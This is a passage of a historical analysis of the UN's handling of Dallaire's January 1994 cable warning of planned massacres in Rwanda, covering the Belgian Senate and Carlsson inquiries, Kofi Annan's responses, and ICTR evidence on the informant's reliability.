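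People involved at the time disagreed about whether Washington would have responded to more information. At the 2014 conference in The Hague, John Shattuck, formerly the State Department's senior human rights official, said that wider knowledge of the cable would have given "ammunition" to those resisting limits on UN peacekeeping. Lynch (2015) reported that Dallaire interrupted to say that President Clinton "did not want to know". Prudence Bushnell, a former deputy assistant secretary of state responsible for Rwanda, supported the view that senior officials had paid little attention to the country.

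Dallaire's answer weakens one of the arguments for his proposed raid. If Washington did not want to know, captured rifles would probably not have produced a stronger mandate. The Council's decision in April to cut the force, when its members already knew about the killings, supports this. However, allowing UNAMIR to search for weapons in January would have required much less of governments than reinforcing it during a war. The rifles might have persuaded them to allow searches, though the failure of Belgium's request in February makes even this doubtful.

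### The risk to the Belgians

The organisers of the January demonstrations had wanted a clash in which they could kill Belgian soldiers. A raid on the arms caches might have given them one, since the Belgians were the obvious troops to lead it. Belgian deaths in January could have brought the Belgian withdrawal forward by three months.

The greatest danger would probably have come after the raid, when extremists could have retaliated against other escorts and guard posts. For the raid itself, Dallaire planned to use overwhelming force, whereas the men who died in April were a small escort that had surrendered its weapons. Events in April showed how vulnerable the escorts and guard posts were. The families of two politicians told the inquiry that UNAMIR guards had fled or done nothing when soldiers came, and the Bangladeshi contingent stopped responding to headquarters in Kigali within days.

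It is uncertain whether Belgium would have left after losses in January. Its government was willing to consider more risk in February, when it asked for a stronger mandate, and in January there would have been no general massacre of civilians or need to evacuate foreigners. But the ten deaths in April were enough to reverse its policy, and similar losses a few months after Somalia could have had the same effect.

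An early Belgian withdrawal would have done serious harm. Other governments would have had until April to replace the Belgians, but none had offered comparable troops when the UN was assembling the mission. Without such troops, UNAMIR might have shrunk or closed before the killing began. By 8 April, about 5,000 people had taken refuge at its field hospital.

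## Disclosure of the cable and the 1999 Independent Inquiry

Boutros-Ghali alluded to Dallaire's cable in a report to the Security Council on 31 May 1994, twenty weeks after Dallaire sent it and almost eight weeks into the genocide. The Independent Inquiry called the passage a "veiled retroactive reference" and "certainly far too late" in the United Nations' *Rwanda Report* (1999).

### The story comes out, 1994 to 1997

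The refusal reached the newspapers that September. An anonymous senior UN official in Kigali told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that UNAMIR had known where weapons and training camps were, had informed New York and had wanted to mount operations, but had been told "it was not in our mandate". The official said Dallaire had wanted to seize weapons as early as December, a month before the informant appeared. The earliest refusal in the Inquiry's account dates from January, so the official may have misremembered the month, or Dallaire may have raised the idea informally.

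The article reported that New York had turned down searches for weapons, but did not mention the informant, the registration of Tutsi, or the written warning of a suspected extermination that New York had received beforehand. The newspaper also wrote, without citing a source, that some of the weapons used in the genocide came from caches UNAMIR had detected.

By 1996 reporters were asking so many questions that the UN spokesman's office gave them a step-by-step chronology, according to the United Nations' *Daily Press Briefing of Spokesman for Secretary-General* (1998). In September 1997 the Washington Post obtained a copy of the cable. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Could Have Hindered Rwanda Killing, Panel Says* described the cable's contents and quoted Alain Destexhe, a Belgian senator, on New York's refusal. Like many later accounts, the article presented the informant's suspicion as a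 definite plan and Dallaire's notice of a raid as a request for permission.

### The Belgian Senate's findings

Destexhe belonged to the Belgian Senate commission that examined the deaths of the ten peacekeepers and the wider failure in Rwanda. The commission heard more than 100 witnesses in 1997 and reported on 6 December. Its report, Mahoux and Verhofstadt's *Parliamentary commission of inquiry regarding the events in Rwanda*, lists 17 areas of failure, most of which concern Belgium's own army and ministers.

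The senators thought that the Council's permanent members, especially the United States, had too much influence over the decision to create UNAMIR. They held Boutros-Ghali's Secretariat and Annan's department responsible for lapses during the mission. They counted the refusal to protect the informant as a separate failure, and said they did not understand how the UN, the United States, France and Belgium had handled a source whose information was "subsequently confirmed by facts". The ICTR judges were later more cautious about concluding that events had confirmed the informant's information.

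Mahoux and Verhofstadt wrote that UNAMIR had lost credibility by leaving the arms caches alone and not reacting to provocations. They believed this passivity had also produced a "psychological disarmament" among the peacekeepers, which partly explained why the prime minister's escort gave up its weapons on 7 April. They blamed this on the UN and Dallaire, and to a lesser degree on the Belgian commanders in Kigali. This is harsh on Dallaire, since New York had ordered much of the passivity over weapons and he had argued against it for weeks. The commission's own recommendations are more favourable to his position. It said that commanders in the field must be able to interpret an unclear mandate or unclear rules of engagement in a crisis.

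The senators reached these conclusions without hearing the officials in New York. Annan, who had become Secretary-General in January 1997, refused to let UN employees testify, and the commission deplored this "in the strongest possible terms". He later cited the UN's privileges and immunities and said that Dallaire had answered many questions in writing. But a Secretary-General can waive the immunity of UN staff, and Annan chose not to. As a result, the Belgian report was strong on what happened in Kigali and Brussels but much weaker on who had decided what at Headquarters.

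### Annan's answers in May 1998

The cable became a personal problem for Annan when the American journalist Philip Gourevitch wrote about it in The New Yorker in May 1998, the week Annan was due in Rwanda. Riza, by then Annan's chief of staff, told Gourevitch that he had sent the reply to Dallaire himself. *UN chief 'knew Rwanda genocide was on the way'* (Usborne, 1998) quotes him as saying "I was responsible", but adding that Annan had not been "oblivious of what was going on". The Global Policy Forum reported that Riza also described the cable as one piece of a continuing daily communication and said that the following months had not corroborated its warning.

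This evidence does not fully support Usborne's headline. Riza's words show that he kept Annan informed about the mission in general, but not what Annan had read by the evening of 10 January or whether he believed it.

The UN replied on 4 May. Annan's spokesman said that the UN had lacked political will, not information (United Nations, *Secretary-General Says Fundamental Failure to Prevent Rwanda Genocide Was Lack of Political*, 1998). Annan took questions in Nairobi the same day, calling the article "an old story which is being rehashed" and saying that "too much has been made of one cable" (United Nations, 1998, transcript). When a reporter asked whether he had any [inaudible, presumably "regrets"] about 1994, he answered, "No, I do not."

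He argued that a peacekeeping commander receives a stream of reports, and that someone has to judge whether the force can act on them without putting more people at risk. He said governments often know about a crisis and do nothing, citing Kosovo and eastern Congo. He agreed with Dallaire that a well-equipped brigade of 5,000 could have saved hundreds of thousands of lives, and said no government had been willing to provide one.

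Much of this was true, but it did not explain why Annan's department had kept the warning from the Security Council. If governments lacked the will to act, that was a reason to make it harder for them to plead ignorance. Annan also asked how a force of "several hundred men" could have contained the killing, but UNAMIR was that small only after the Council cut it in April. In January it had more than 2,000 troops, and Dallaire had proposed to search one cache.

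In New York, Juan Carlos Brandt, a UN spokesman, told correspondents that everybody who needed to be informed had been informed. One correspondent pointed out that Karel Kovanda, the Security Council's president in January 1994, said nobody had told him. Brandt replied that this was Kovanda's prerogative. He would not concede that the UN had "dropped the ball".

Brandt relied on the chronology from 1996. He said that Headquarters had authorised UNAMIR on 3 February to help the Rwandan authorities recover illegal arms, and that on 21 March it had approved operational plans the mission had drawn up with them. The first claim is a generous reading of a cable in which Headquarters told UNAMIR it could not take an active role. The second would matter more, because it would mean Headquarters had begun to give way two weeks before the President's death. However, the Inquiry's account of March does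 not mention any such plans, so Brandt's statement is weak evidence for them.

Annan spoke to Rwanda's parliament on 7 May. Anastase Gasana, the foreign minister who had asked the Council to act quickly in October 1993, spoke first. According to the United Nations' *Secretary-General's Visit to Rwanda, 7* (1998), Gasana asked a series of questions about the part the UN and the League of Nations had played in the country's history. In the text that the United Nations (1998) released, Annan answered that the world "must deeply repent this failure" and that "we see the signs which then were not recognized". He also said that the horror had come "from within".

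That evening Rwanda's president, vice-president and prime minister stayed away from a dinner in Annan's honour. The Los Angeles Times' *Officials Lambaste, Snub Leader of U.N* (1998) reported that a presidential spokesman said they were protesting at the "arrogance" of the speech, because Annan had talked about atonement by Rwandans but was not prepared to atone himself. IPS's *Annan’s Qualified Apology for Inaction in Rwanda* (1998) noted that he had put much of the blame on other nations.

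On Monday the UN said that information was not lacking, and on Thursday Annan said that nobody had recognised the signs. Both statements can be true if officials had the information but misread it. Saying so would mean admitting a failure by Annan's own department, whereas blaming a lack of "political will" was mainly a criticism of governments.

Eight months later, Riza admitted in the Frontline documentary *The Triumph of Evil*, broadcast in January 1999, that he and his colleagues had not given the information "the importance and the correct interpretation that it deserved" (Bradshaw and Loeterman, 1999). When the interviewer asked whether this was a mistake, he said, "Oh, certainly." Asked whether it had cost lives, he answered, "Eventually, yes, three months later."

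### How the Inquiry worked

On 18 March 1999 Annan told the Security Council that he intended to appoint an independent inquiry into the UN's actions in Rwanda, and the Council supported him. In May he chose Ingvar Carlsson, a former prime minister of Sweden, as chairman, and Han Sung-Joo, a former foreign minister of South Korea, and Rufus Kupolati, a retired Nigerian lieutenant-general, as the other members. They started work on 17 June and had six months to finish.

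The inquiry's terms of reference covered October 1993 to July 1994. Its members were to establish a chronology, evaluate how UNAMIR's mandate and resources had affected the UN's response, draw conclusions and identify lessons. Annan promised unrestricted access to UN documents and staff. The members examined the central archives and the files of Boutros-Ghali's office, the peacekeeping and political departments, and UNAMIR itself. They interviewed more than 100 people in Rwanda, Tanzania, Brussels, Paris, New York and Washington. The official version of their report, usually called the Carlsson report, is the United Nations' *Letter dated 15 December 1999 from the Secretary-General addressed to the President* (1999), document S/1999/1257, which is 82 pages long.

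This method suited the cable well, because the Inquiry's members could read the messages in both directions and question the people who wrote them, which the Belgian senators could not do. The Inquiry was less able to explain what governments had done. Carlsson told reporters that the team had not seen national papers and had been unable to interview Madeleine Albright, the American ambassador to the UN in 1994 and by then Secretary of State, although it had spoken to other senior American officials. The Inquiry still established that the United States had proposed amendments to resolution 872 that weakened the mandate, including on the disarmament of civilians. Susan Rice's emails from the time are consistent with this finding.

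Annan had appointed the team that was to examine his own conduct. According to the United Nations' *Press Conference on Report of Rwanda Inquiry Team* (1999), when a journalist asked whether Annan had been guilty of negligence, Carlsson answered that the team's task was to find out the truth, not to enforce accountability. His answer was consistent with the terms of reference, which also meant that nobody would decide whether any official should answer personally for the mistakes.

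### What the Inquiry found about the cable

The United Nations inquiry reported that "views diverge" on whether the mandate permitted the raid. Dallaire maintained that it did, while Baril, Annan, Riza and Annabi firmly believed that it did not. The inquiry's members thought the answer depended on the mandate's reference to a weapons-secure area "established by the parties". They recalled that the Security Council had deliberately weakened UNAMIR's role in that area, and they noted that the orders from New York showed concern about a trap and about the mission's safety. Given the context, they did "not see reason to criticize" the Secretariat's decision on the mandate issue.

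This stops short of saying that Dallaire was wrong. Carlsson was less careful at the press conference, where he told reporters that the mandate had not covered searching for the caches.

The same pages say that "serious mistakes were made in dealing with the cable".

| Mistake | Responsible | The Inquiry's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The cable went only to Baril | Dallaire | It needed the immediate attention of at least the under-secretaries-general for peacekeeping and political affairs |
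| Nobody briefed Boutros-Ghali | Annan and Riza | The caution of their orders shows that they knew the information was significant |
| The Security Council was not told | The Secretariat | Telling three embassies was not enough; the latest acceptable moment was early February, when UNAMIR reported that the President had done nothing |
| Nobody kept pressing Habyarimana | Not specified | Having chosen to rely on him, the UN should have put him under constant pressure |
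| The Council was not asked to reconsider the mandate | The Secretariat | If the mandate ruled out searches, this was a fundamental weakness with dire risks |
| The orders presumed that Habyarimana knew nothing | Headquarters | Dallaire had complained to him about arms for his supporters only a week earlier |
| The threat to the Belgians was not followed up | The Secretariat | It affected the contingent's safety and the whole strategy for UNAMIR |

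Some of these mistakes were more serious than others. Dallaire's choice of addressee did little harm inside the peacekeeping department, because Baril showed the cable to its leaders, but it may have mattered in the political department. James Jonah did not see the cable when it arrived. He was the official most likely to connect it with the earlier report of planned killings, because he had warned Habyarimana about them only a month before.

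The criticism of the order's premise, that the President was ignorant, depends on what Riza knew. The United Nations inquiry found Dallaire's earlier complaint in the archives but did not say in its conclusions whether Riza had read about it when he wrote the order. Dallaire certainly knew, and could have objected to the premise. Presuming the President's ignorance as a diplomatic courtesy would have done little harm if Headquarters had acted when the 48 hours ran out.

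The inquiry's members found it "incomprehensible" that the UN had not done more to follow up the information. The point about the Belgians is also relevant, because the UN spent the next two months threatening the kind of withdrawal that the extremists wanted. On 1 March Boutros-Ghali told Habyarimana's envoy, the minister André Ntagerura, that UNAMIR could withdraw within 15 days unless there was political progress. According to the inquiry's account of the meeting, Boutros-Ghali dealt only with the political deadlock. The members concluded that such threats could have encouraged the extremists to obstruct the agreement.

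### Whether these findings fit together

The Inquiry excused the refusal but condemned almost everything around it because it was answering two separate questions. It asked whether Headquarters could reasonably read the mandate as forbidding the raid, and what Headquarters should have done after reading it that way. The second question is more pressing if the reading was defensible, because officials who believed that only the Security Council could allow a search knew they needed to approach the Council, and they did not.

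The excuse covers only the legal question about the raid. New York had also forbidden reconnaissance and refused to protect the informant, and the Inquiry's conclusions on the cable assess neither decision. This omission matters because those two decisions did the most to stop UNAMIR from finding out whether the warning was true. The Belgian senators had at least recognized the importance of the refusal to protect the informant.

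The Inquiry also did not decide whether the refusal was wise. It cited the fear of a trap and concern for the mission's safety to support a finding about the mandate, but did not weigh them against the risk of doing nothing.

The Inquiry's finding about the extremists is harder to reconcile with its other findings. It held that they could infer from New York's instructions that UNAMIR would not act firmly against arms caches. If Headquarters was entitled to refuse the raids, this was a harmful side effect of a legitimate decision. It was a fault only if the UN had another way to show that arming the militia would have consequences. The UN could have done so by telling the Council, speaking publicly or enforcing its own deadline. The Inquiry's members do not say this explicitly, but only this reading makes their report consistent.

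The Inquiry was inconsistent about the rules of engagement. It considered it reasonable for Dallaire to treat his November 1993 draft as approved, since nobody had answered it. That draft went well beyond self-defence, yet the Inquiry also wrote in its conclusions that UNAMIR "was under rules of engagement not to use force except in self defence".

Baril told the United Nations inquiry that he considered the draft rules good, that they served as guidelines, and that Headquarters had no procedure for formally approving them. If so, the silence from New York was partly administrative and not only a way of avoiding a difficult question. A senior UNAMIR officer said the rules did not conform to reality and that he had ignored them. After the genocide began, the mission sent the draft to New York again, and Headquarters did not object to the paragraph on crimes against humanity. The rules for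 the enlarged force later omitted that paragraph, and UNAMIR never acted on it.

On the morning of 7 April, Riza told Dallaire by telephone that UNAMIR was not to fire until fired upon. In a later interview quoted by Human Rights Watch, however, he said that Dallaire had broad authority and that "nobody would have blamed" peacekeepers for opening fire to save lives. Human Rights Watch adds that this was not the official position at the time.

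Annan argued in a later BBC interview that telling the Council would have achieved nothing. MyJoyOnline quoted him as saying "We knew we will not get the mandate" for more assertive action. He was probably right, given how the permanent members treated Belgium's request in February. But by not asking, the Secretariat made the Council's decision for it and allowed its members to say afterwards that they had not known. At the press conference in December 1999, a correspondent described the result, with the Council blaming the Secretariat for a lack of information and the Secretariat blaming the Council for a lack of a mandate. Carlsson replied that there was "no mathematical formula for apportioning blame".

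The Inquiry took the same position on troop numbers. It accepted that the Secretariat was probably right that the Council would never approve 4,500 soldiers, but still blamed it for recommending fewer than its own reconnaissance mission thought necessary. This standard is demanding for officials who have to work with the Council every day, but it is sound, because governments can be held accountable for refusing a request only if someone has made it.

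### The cable's place in the wider report

The report covers the cable in part of one of its 19 sets of conclusions. The Inquiry's members considered the "overriding failure" to be a lack of resources and will. Governments and the Secretariat had not planned, sized, deployed or instructed UNAMIR for a peace process in serious trouble. On this view, the mistakes of January and February further weakened a weak mission but were not the main reason the UN failed.

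Analysis was poor from the beginning. Dallaire acknowledged that his reconnaissance team of August 1993 had lacked the political competence to understand the situation. The team apparently did not know about Ndiaye's report on the massacres of Tutsi, published a week before it left. Dallaire told the United Nations inquiry that he would have reconsidered the size of the force if he had read the report. The inquiry's members held the UN's Centre for Human Rights and Annan's department responsible for the oversight.

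Han told reporters that the Secretariat would have found it "difficult, if not impossible" to foresee a genocide on the strength of Dallaire's cable. When one of them asked how that could be, given the cable's language, he answered that the Secretariat lacked the expertise and analytical capacity. His defence is reasonable if officials needed to be sure. But the report he had signed sets a lower threshold, under which information that somebody is planning to exterminate a group of people requires "an immediate and determined response". By that standard, Riza did not have to conclude that genocide was coming before sending someone to inspect the rifles.

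In the report's most disputed sentence, the members wrote that 2,500 troops should have been able to stop, or at least reduce, the killings that followed the plane crash in April. They immediately added that UNAMIR's problems had left it almost paralysed. They seem to have meant that 2,500 properly trained, equipped and commanded soldiers could have done this, rather than the force that was in Kigali. The passage includes no military calculation.

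Other estimates vary widely. A State Department official told the Los Angeles Times in 1994 that only "tens of thousands of troops" could have halted the killing or ended the war. The Belgian senators thought that the Western soldiers in Kigali and neighbouring countries could together have prevented killing on such a scale. Tripodi (2025) argues in *Rwanda 1994* that UNAMIR could have stopped the genocide even with its small, poorly equipped force, and blames its leadership. Part of the disagreement is about the task, since protecting people in the capital during the first days needed far fewer troops than ending a civil war and massacres across the country.

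### How people received the report

Annan responded on 16 December 1999, the day the UN released the report. He acknowledged the failure on the organisation's behalf and expressed "deep remorse" (United Nations, *Kofi Annan Emphasizes Commitment to Enabling UN Never Again to Fail in*, 1999). He said he fully accepted the conclusions, including those about Secretariat officials, "of whom I myself was one". Writing in a German journal on the UN, Schuerings pointed out that he had expressly included himself (*Versagen im Angesicht des Völkermords*, 2000).

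Annan's response was very different from his remarks in Nairobi nineteen months earlier. He still said that the force had been "neither mandated nor equipped" for what was needed, and he did not mention the cable. He accepted the criticism of his department as a whole without discussing any of his own decisions.

Journalists at the press conference that day thought the inquiry's members had been too lenient. One asked Carlsson why the team was "apologizing for the Secretariat", and he denied that it was. Kupolati said that the Secretariat had not ignored the cable, since four more had passed between New York and Kigali within 24 hours, and that it had "reacted appropriately" before failing to follow up. The quick replies are a weak defence, because they stopped UNAMIR from investigating. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum later took a sterner view based on the released cables, and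 stresses that the department remained passive when Booh Booh and Dallaire jointly and repeatedly asked for a more assertive approach.

The Security Council waited four months to discuss the report, meeting on 14 April 2000. Carlsson told it that the lesson of the cable was that the Secretariat must share with the whole Council any information about a threat to exterminate a population, and that action must follow. Peter van Walsum of the Netherlands made the sharpest comment on the cable. According to the United Nations (2000) record, he said that replying only that the raid would exceed the mandate was not a proper way to handle it. He accepted that Rwanda's seat on the Council complicated matters, but said the Secretariat should have informed the other 14 members without delay.

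Jeremy Greenstock, speaking for Britain, a permanent member of the Council, came closest to defending the Secretariat. He conceded that there seemed to have been a perception, probably justified, that the Council had no stomach for the unadorned truth. That perception explains why officials filtered what they passed on, though the Inquiry had already refused to accept it as an excuse.

Malaysia's delegate, Mohammad Kamal Yan Yahaya, complained that the Inquiry had taken evidence from only one side, the RPF and its collaborators, and should also have interviewed Rwandans in exile. This is wrong about the findings on the cable, which rest on the UN's own messages and officials. The complaint is stronger against the Inquiry's account of how New York's orders affected the extremists, because its conclusions cite no one from the extremists' side.

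The Inquiry left the wider conduct of individual governments to other bodies and said that a panel of the Organisation of African Unity would give the regional view. That panel, led by Ketumile Masire, a former president of Botswana, published *Rwanda: The Preventable Genocide* in July 2000 and criticised particular countries much more severely. It blamed the United States above all for the Security Council's inaction, criticised France for supporting Habyarimana's government and Belgium for withdrawing, and called for reparations to Rwanda. If the panel was right about the United States, a briefing on the cable would probably not have changed the Council's policy in January, but the American delegation would at least have had to oppose a stronger mandate after hearing the warning.

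Annan later went further than he had in 1999, telling a conference on the genocide that he could have done more himself, according to Globalnyt's *Angrende Annan om Rwanda*. At the same conference, Rwanda's foreign minister, Charles Murigande, said that governments had failed to intervene despite plenty of warning, including from a UN rapporteur and numerous non-governmental organisations.

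## The informant's reliability: evidence from the tribunal and the archives

The cable's value as a warning depends partly on whether its source was reliable, and most of the evidence about him appeared after the Independent Inquiry had finished. The source, Jean-Pierre Abubakar Turatsinze, never testified in court. His widow, Genevieve, gave ICTR investigators a statement in 2003, which Dobbs published in 2014 although the tribunal still considered it confidential. At the tribunal, UNAMIR officers described their meetings with him, and former members of the Interahamwe and the MRND described working with him. Several of these former colleagues were in prison for genocide or awaiting trial for it, and the judges treated their evidence with caution.

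### From driver to intermediary

Turatsinze married Genevieve in 1990, when he was driving for Donat Hakizimana, the MRND politician who governed Kibuye prefecture. That October Hakizimana became head of Rwandan intelligence and took his driver with him to Kigali. Turatsinze found a new patron in Mathieu Ngirumpatse, later the MRND's president, who used him as a go-between with the Interahamwe. Turatsinze told UNAMIR that he had once served in the Rwandan president's security. His widow's account, as Dobbs summarises it, doesn't mention such a post, so he may have been exaggerating his job with the intelligence chief.

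Turatsinze's father was Hutu, his mother and wife were Tutsi, and he had converted to Islam, the religion of fewer than 2 per cent of Rwandans. Dobbs finds it difficult to explain why the Interahamwe would trust such a man with a mission to exterminate his relatives. But Rwandans officially took their father's ethnicity, so Turatsinze would have counted as Hutu. A local MRND chairman testified that his vice-chair was Tutsi. And if the party's leaders turned to extermination only late, or told few people about it, they had no reason to exclude Turatsinze earlier.

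The informant's wife, Genevieve, said he told her in late 1993 or early 1994 that the ruling party was "planning to commit some massacres of people". He said that if he stayed in the party, he would have to start by killing her and his mother. She understood that the victims would be Tutsi. Her statement is the best evidence that he believed what he told UNAMIR, since he had no obvious reason to invent such a story for her. But she was recalling the conversation nine years later, after the genocide, and he may have been sharing the same inference with her that he gave the peacekeepers.

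He also had self-interested reasons to leave. His superiors found him arrogant and undisciplined, and suspected him of selling the militia's weapons to a rebel group in Burundi. Two witnesses at the tribunal had heard rumours of such sales, and one of them, a local Interahamwe leader whom the court called HH, said that Turatsinze had mentioned the accusation to him. Another witness said that Turatsinze gave him a gun around the turn of the year and asked for it back two or three weeks later, to prove to the army that he had distributed the weapons. He might well have done this if some of the weapons were missing. By 10 January he may have needed protection from his own employers, whatever he thought of their plans.

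The cable described Turatsinze as a "top level trainer" who had trained 300 men himself. *The Prosecutor v. Édouard Karemera and Matthieu Ngirumpatse* (2012), the ICTR's judgment on two of the MRND's leaders, summarises contrary evidence from Captain Frank Claeys, who was at the first meeting. Claeys said that Turatsinze claimed to be responsible for the training, but never to be a soldier or to have taught the men in person. Claeys assumed that Turatsinze organised the transport and barracks. Some of the exaggeration may therefore have arisen between the meeting and the cable, which Dallaire wrote from Marchal's account.

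Ngirumpatse and Joseph Nzirorera, the party's national secretary, told the court that Turatsinze was an uneducated driver who ran errands. The judges instead found beyond reasonable doubt that he was the liaison between the Interahamwe nationwide and the party's leadership. Dobbs writes that Turatsinze exaggerated his importance, which seems right about his military credentials but not about his access.

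### From informant to RPF recruit

UNAMIR officers met Turatsinze at least four more times in the month after the cable. On 12 January he arrived late and explained that party leaders had been asking him why the weapons had not yet been distributed and wanted him to speed up. He was thus very probably the source for Booh Booh's report to New York the next day that the MRND's president had ordered a faster distribution. When Turatsinze asked whether to prevent the distribution or take the weapons back, UNAMIR told him to hand them out as slowly as possible.

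The informant said the militia moved its caches about once a week, so his information would have gone out of date quickly. On 13 January he said that the rifles in the party building could stay there only until the following Monday night. He also said that 200 of his people would carry small weapons to a meeting in Nyamirambo, a district of Kigali, on 16 January, a prediction UNAMIR could have checked. The MRND held a rally there that day, but the judgment does not record whether anyone looked for the weapons.

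The informant kept supplying information after UNAMIR refused him asylum on 20 January. In *Annexe 46*, Dallaire recalls a meeting around 22 January at which the informant named about 20 hiding places and warned that UNAMIR's headquarters had been infiltrated. If he had invented everything, he had little reason to continue after the refusal, unless he hoped the UN would reverse its decision. His refusal to show the lists of Tutsi is harder to interpret. He may have been holding back the most valuable thing he had, or the lists may not have existed.

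The last meeting in the published records took place on 10 February, when the informant said he was leaving for Congo. Dallaire placed the final meeting in the second half of February, but he was testifying from memory ten years later.

Turatsinze went to Tanzania instead, where he met relatives who belonged to the RPF. About two weeks before Habyarimana's death, he joined the rebels in northern Rwanda. Late in 1994 Abdoul Karim Harelimana, a Muslim member of the new government, sent word to the family that Turatsinze had been "killed in battle". Genevieve never learned where or how he died, and was not certain he was dead.

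### How others judged him

Claeys thought the information from the first meeting was too precise to be untrue, but he believed UNAMIR still had to verify it. Dallaire told the ICTR that checks had convinced his staff that the informant was telling the truth, and that reports from other sources seemed to match the informant's account. He said that, as commander, he always kept some doubt.

UNAMIR had nobody trained to evaluate the informant, so it sent his reports to Belgian military intelligence in Brussels. In a report of 2 February 1994, Major Hock, the analyst for Rwanda, described the information about weapons caches as neither "very reliable" nor "particularly useable". He told the Belgian Senate in 1997 that the man was a deserter and therefore unreliable from the start, and that such people often offer their services for money or in the hope of becoming refugees.

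These were sensible reasons for caution, but Hock took them too far. A man who wants asylum has a motive to exaggerate, but also to offer true information that his hosts can check, and Turatsinze had offered to show them the rifles. Hock also dismissed the information about the weapons three weeks after a UN officer had seen some of them. Either nobody told him about the sighting or he gave it too little weight. The Belgian senators criticised him and his service for paying too little attention to Turatsinze and declining Turatsinze's requests for protection.

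The French embassy had allowed that the informant's story might be true or a political manoeuvre, which was the better judgement given what anyone knew at the time.

In January 1994 Twagiramungu had total confidence in the informant, Turatsinze, but in 1997 he told the Belgian Senate that Turatsinze was a "little bandit" and that such people lie or sell information for advantage. In between, Twagiramungu had become prime minister with the RPF's support, broken with it and gone into exile in Belgium. Dobbs thinks the two judgments reflect Twagiramungu's politics more than Turatsinze's reliability, and neither deserves much weight.

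Booh Booh testified for Nzirorera's defence in 2010. He recalled Twagiramungu describing the informant as a Tutsi, a deserter from the Interahamwe and an idiot. He also said that more than a thousand UNAMIR patrols had found only nine pistols. The judges gave his doubts about the weapons no weight, because he had regularly received reports that mentioned the caches. They also thought his testimony reflected bitterness about the publicity Dallaire had received. Other witnesses said the party hid its weapons before searches, which would explain why the patrols found so few.

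### What the tribunal found proved

The ICTR's *The Prosecutor v. Théoneste Bagosora et al* (2008), the judgment on Colonel Bagosora and three other officers, spends about 120 pages on the alleged planning of the genocide, about five of them on "Jean-Pierre". According to Dobbs, its findings on him were mixed. The judges accepted that the army had armed and trained the militia, but rejected his claim that the army had given him commando training.

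In their 2012 judgment on Karemera and Ngirumpatse, the ICTR judges found beyond reasonable doubt that Interahamwe members received military training from 1993, in army camps and elsewhere. Ngirumpatse and other national leaders of the MRND had arranged the training with the defence minister, his chief of staff, local officials and parts of the army. The judges also found that the army had supplied the militia with firearms, and that the party's leaders had agreed to this, agreed to stockpile more for later, and arranged to hide the weapons. Ngirumpatse's denials to UNAMIR in January 1994 were therefore false.

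These findings confirm most of the cable's factual claims, and they do not depend on Turatsinze alone. Claeys relayed some of the evidence from him, but HH testified that over three days he and Turatsinze handed out rifles to 20 local militia leaders in Kigali, who signed for them. HH recalled a stock of 600 guns and heard that 480 had gone out. The cable mentioned 245. If HH was right, Turatsinze told UNAMIR about fewer than half of the stock, perhaps because he had already sold some of the guns or did not want to admit how many he had handled.

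Another witness, a local official called UB, estimated that more than 1,700 people had trained in the camps. His estimate is close to the cable's figure, but he gave it in 2006, when the cable had been famous for years. The judges made no finding on the number.

### What it did not find proved

The judges were not convinced that the leaders had trained and armed the militia to kill Tutsi civilians. Most of the prosecution witnesses who spoke about the training's purpose said it was meant to help the army against the RPF or to protect officials. In February 1993 Ngirumpatse had written to Habyarimana urging secret training for young civilians, which he presented as a defence against an RPF conquest.

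Two witnesses said the training was for killing Tutsi. One relied on how Kigali's prefect had used the word "enemy", and the other on what trained militiamen said when drunk. A third said the party wanted to test its capacity for genocide in case the war resumed, but did not explain how he knew. The judges called this evidence speculative. They reached the same conclusion about the weapons, which witnesses had described as protection against RPF attacks.

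The evidence about lists was more complicated:

- HH said the militia listed only people suspected of helping the RPF, such as Tutsi who held meetings at night or sent their children to join it. He was sure that those listed were among the first people killed after 6 April.
- UB said the militia took a census of Tutsi in each neighbourhood and sent the results up to the party's leadership.
- Claeys repeated what Turatsinze had told him, that he had orders to register houses where Tutsi lived and that the inventory was unfinished.
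- A witness called T, who had held a high position in the Interahamwe, knew of no lists drawn up by the militia and saw no need for them, because people in each neighbourhood knew one another.

The judges found none of this sufficient. They preferred HH to Claeys and UB on the scope of the lists because HH, as an Interahamwe leader, would have helped to prepare them. By the same reasoning, Turatsinze was even better placed to know. HH testified that local leaders gave their reports to Turatsinze, who compiled them into a master list for the party's national secretary. But the court could not question Turatsinze and had only a peacekeeper's memory of what he had said.

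The judges also thought there was little need to register Tutsi whose ethnicity everyone already knew. That makes a complete register less likely, though organisations often collect information they do not need. Quite possibly, the order concerned people suspected of supporting the RPF, and Turatsinze or the officers who passed on his account exaggerated its scope.

### "Not proved" and "false"

Criminal judges may convict only if the evidence leaves no reasonable doubt. When they infer a conspiracy from circumstantial evidence, it must be the only reasonable inference. A judge who thought it 80 per cent likely that the party was arming men to kill Tutsi would therefore have to find the allegation not proved, even though that likelihood would alarm a commander deciding whether to send out a patrol.

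The finding therefore does not show that Turatsinze was wrong about the militia's purpose, but it is more than a technicality. The judges said that the prosecution's witnesses were guessing, including some who had been close to the party's leaders, not that the prosecution had narrowly missed a high standard. If many insiders had known of an extermination order in 1993, the prosecution should have been able to find better evidence of it.

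Appeals did not change this. In the ICTR's *Théoneste Bagosora, Anatole Nsengiyumva v. The Prosecutor* (2011), the Appeals Chamber reduced Bagosora's life sentence to 35 years, and the acquittals for conspiracy stood. In 2014, it upheld the life sentences of Karemera and Ngirumpatse.

### Was the genocide planned in advance?

Prosecutors at the ICTR argued that the preparations began years earlier. At the start of Bagosora's trial in 2002, prosecutor Chile Eboe-Osuji described a 1991 army commission's report, which had defined "the enemy", as the birth certificate of the genocidal plan. The judges did not find a conspiracy before 7 April 1994. According to Justice Info's *'Military I' Verdict Is a Fundamental Judgement at ICTR* (2008), they were still refusing to accept the prosecution's argument for a common criminal intent.

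The 2012 judgment did find a later conspiracy. It held that by 25 May 1994 at the latest, when the wartime government issued its instructions on "civil defence", Karemera and Ngirumpatse had joined an agreement to destroy the Tutsi. The judges stressed that they were deciding whether these two men had conspired, "and not whether there was a plan or conspiracy to commit genocide in Rwanda". People on both sides of the debate over an early plan sometimes cite the tribunal as if it had settled the question.

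Those who doubt an early plan argue that Rwanda's leaders were preparing for renewed war, and that extremists chose extermination only after the President's death. The training, the rifles and the lists of RPF suspects fit this account. Those who believe there was a plan reply that the killing began too quickly and in too many places to have been improvised, and that several warnings had described it.

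*Annexe 16* (2010), part of a French collection of documents on the genocide, groups the informant's warning, reported in the cable, with an anonymous letter of 3 December 1993 in which senior Rwandan officers told Dallaire of a "Machiavellian plan" by the presidency. It treats both as retrospective support for the thesis that the genocide was planned.

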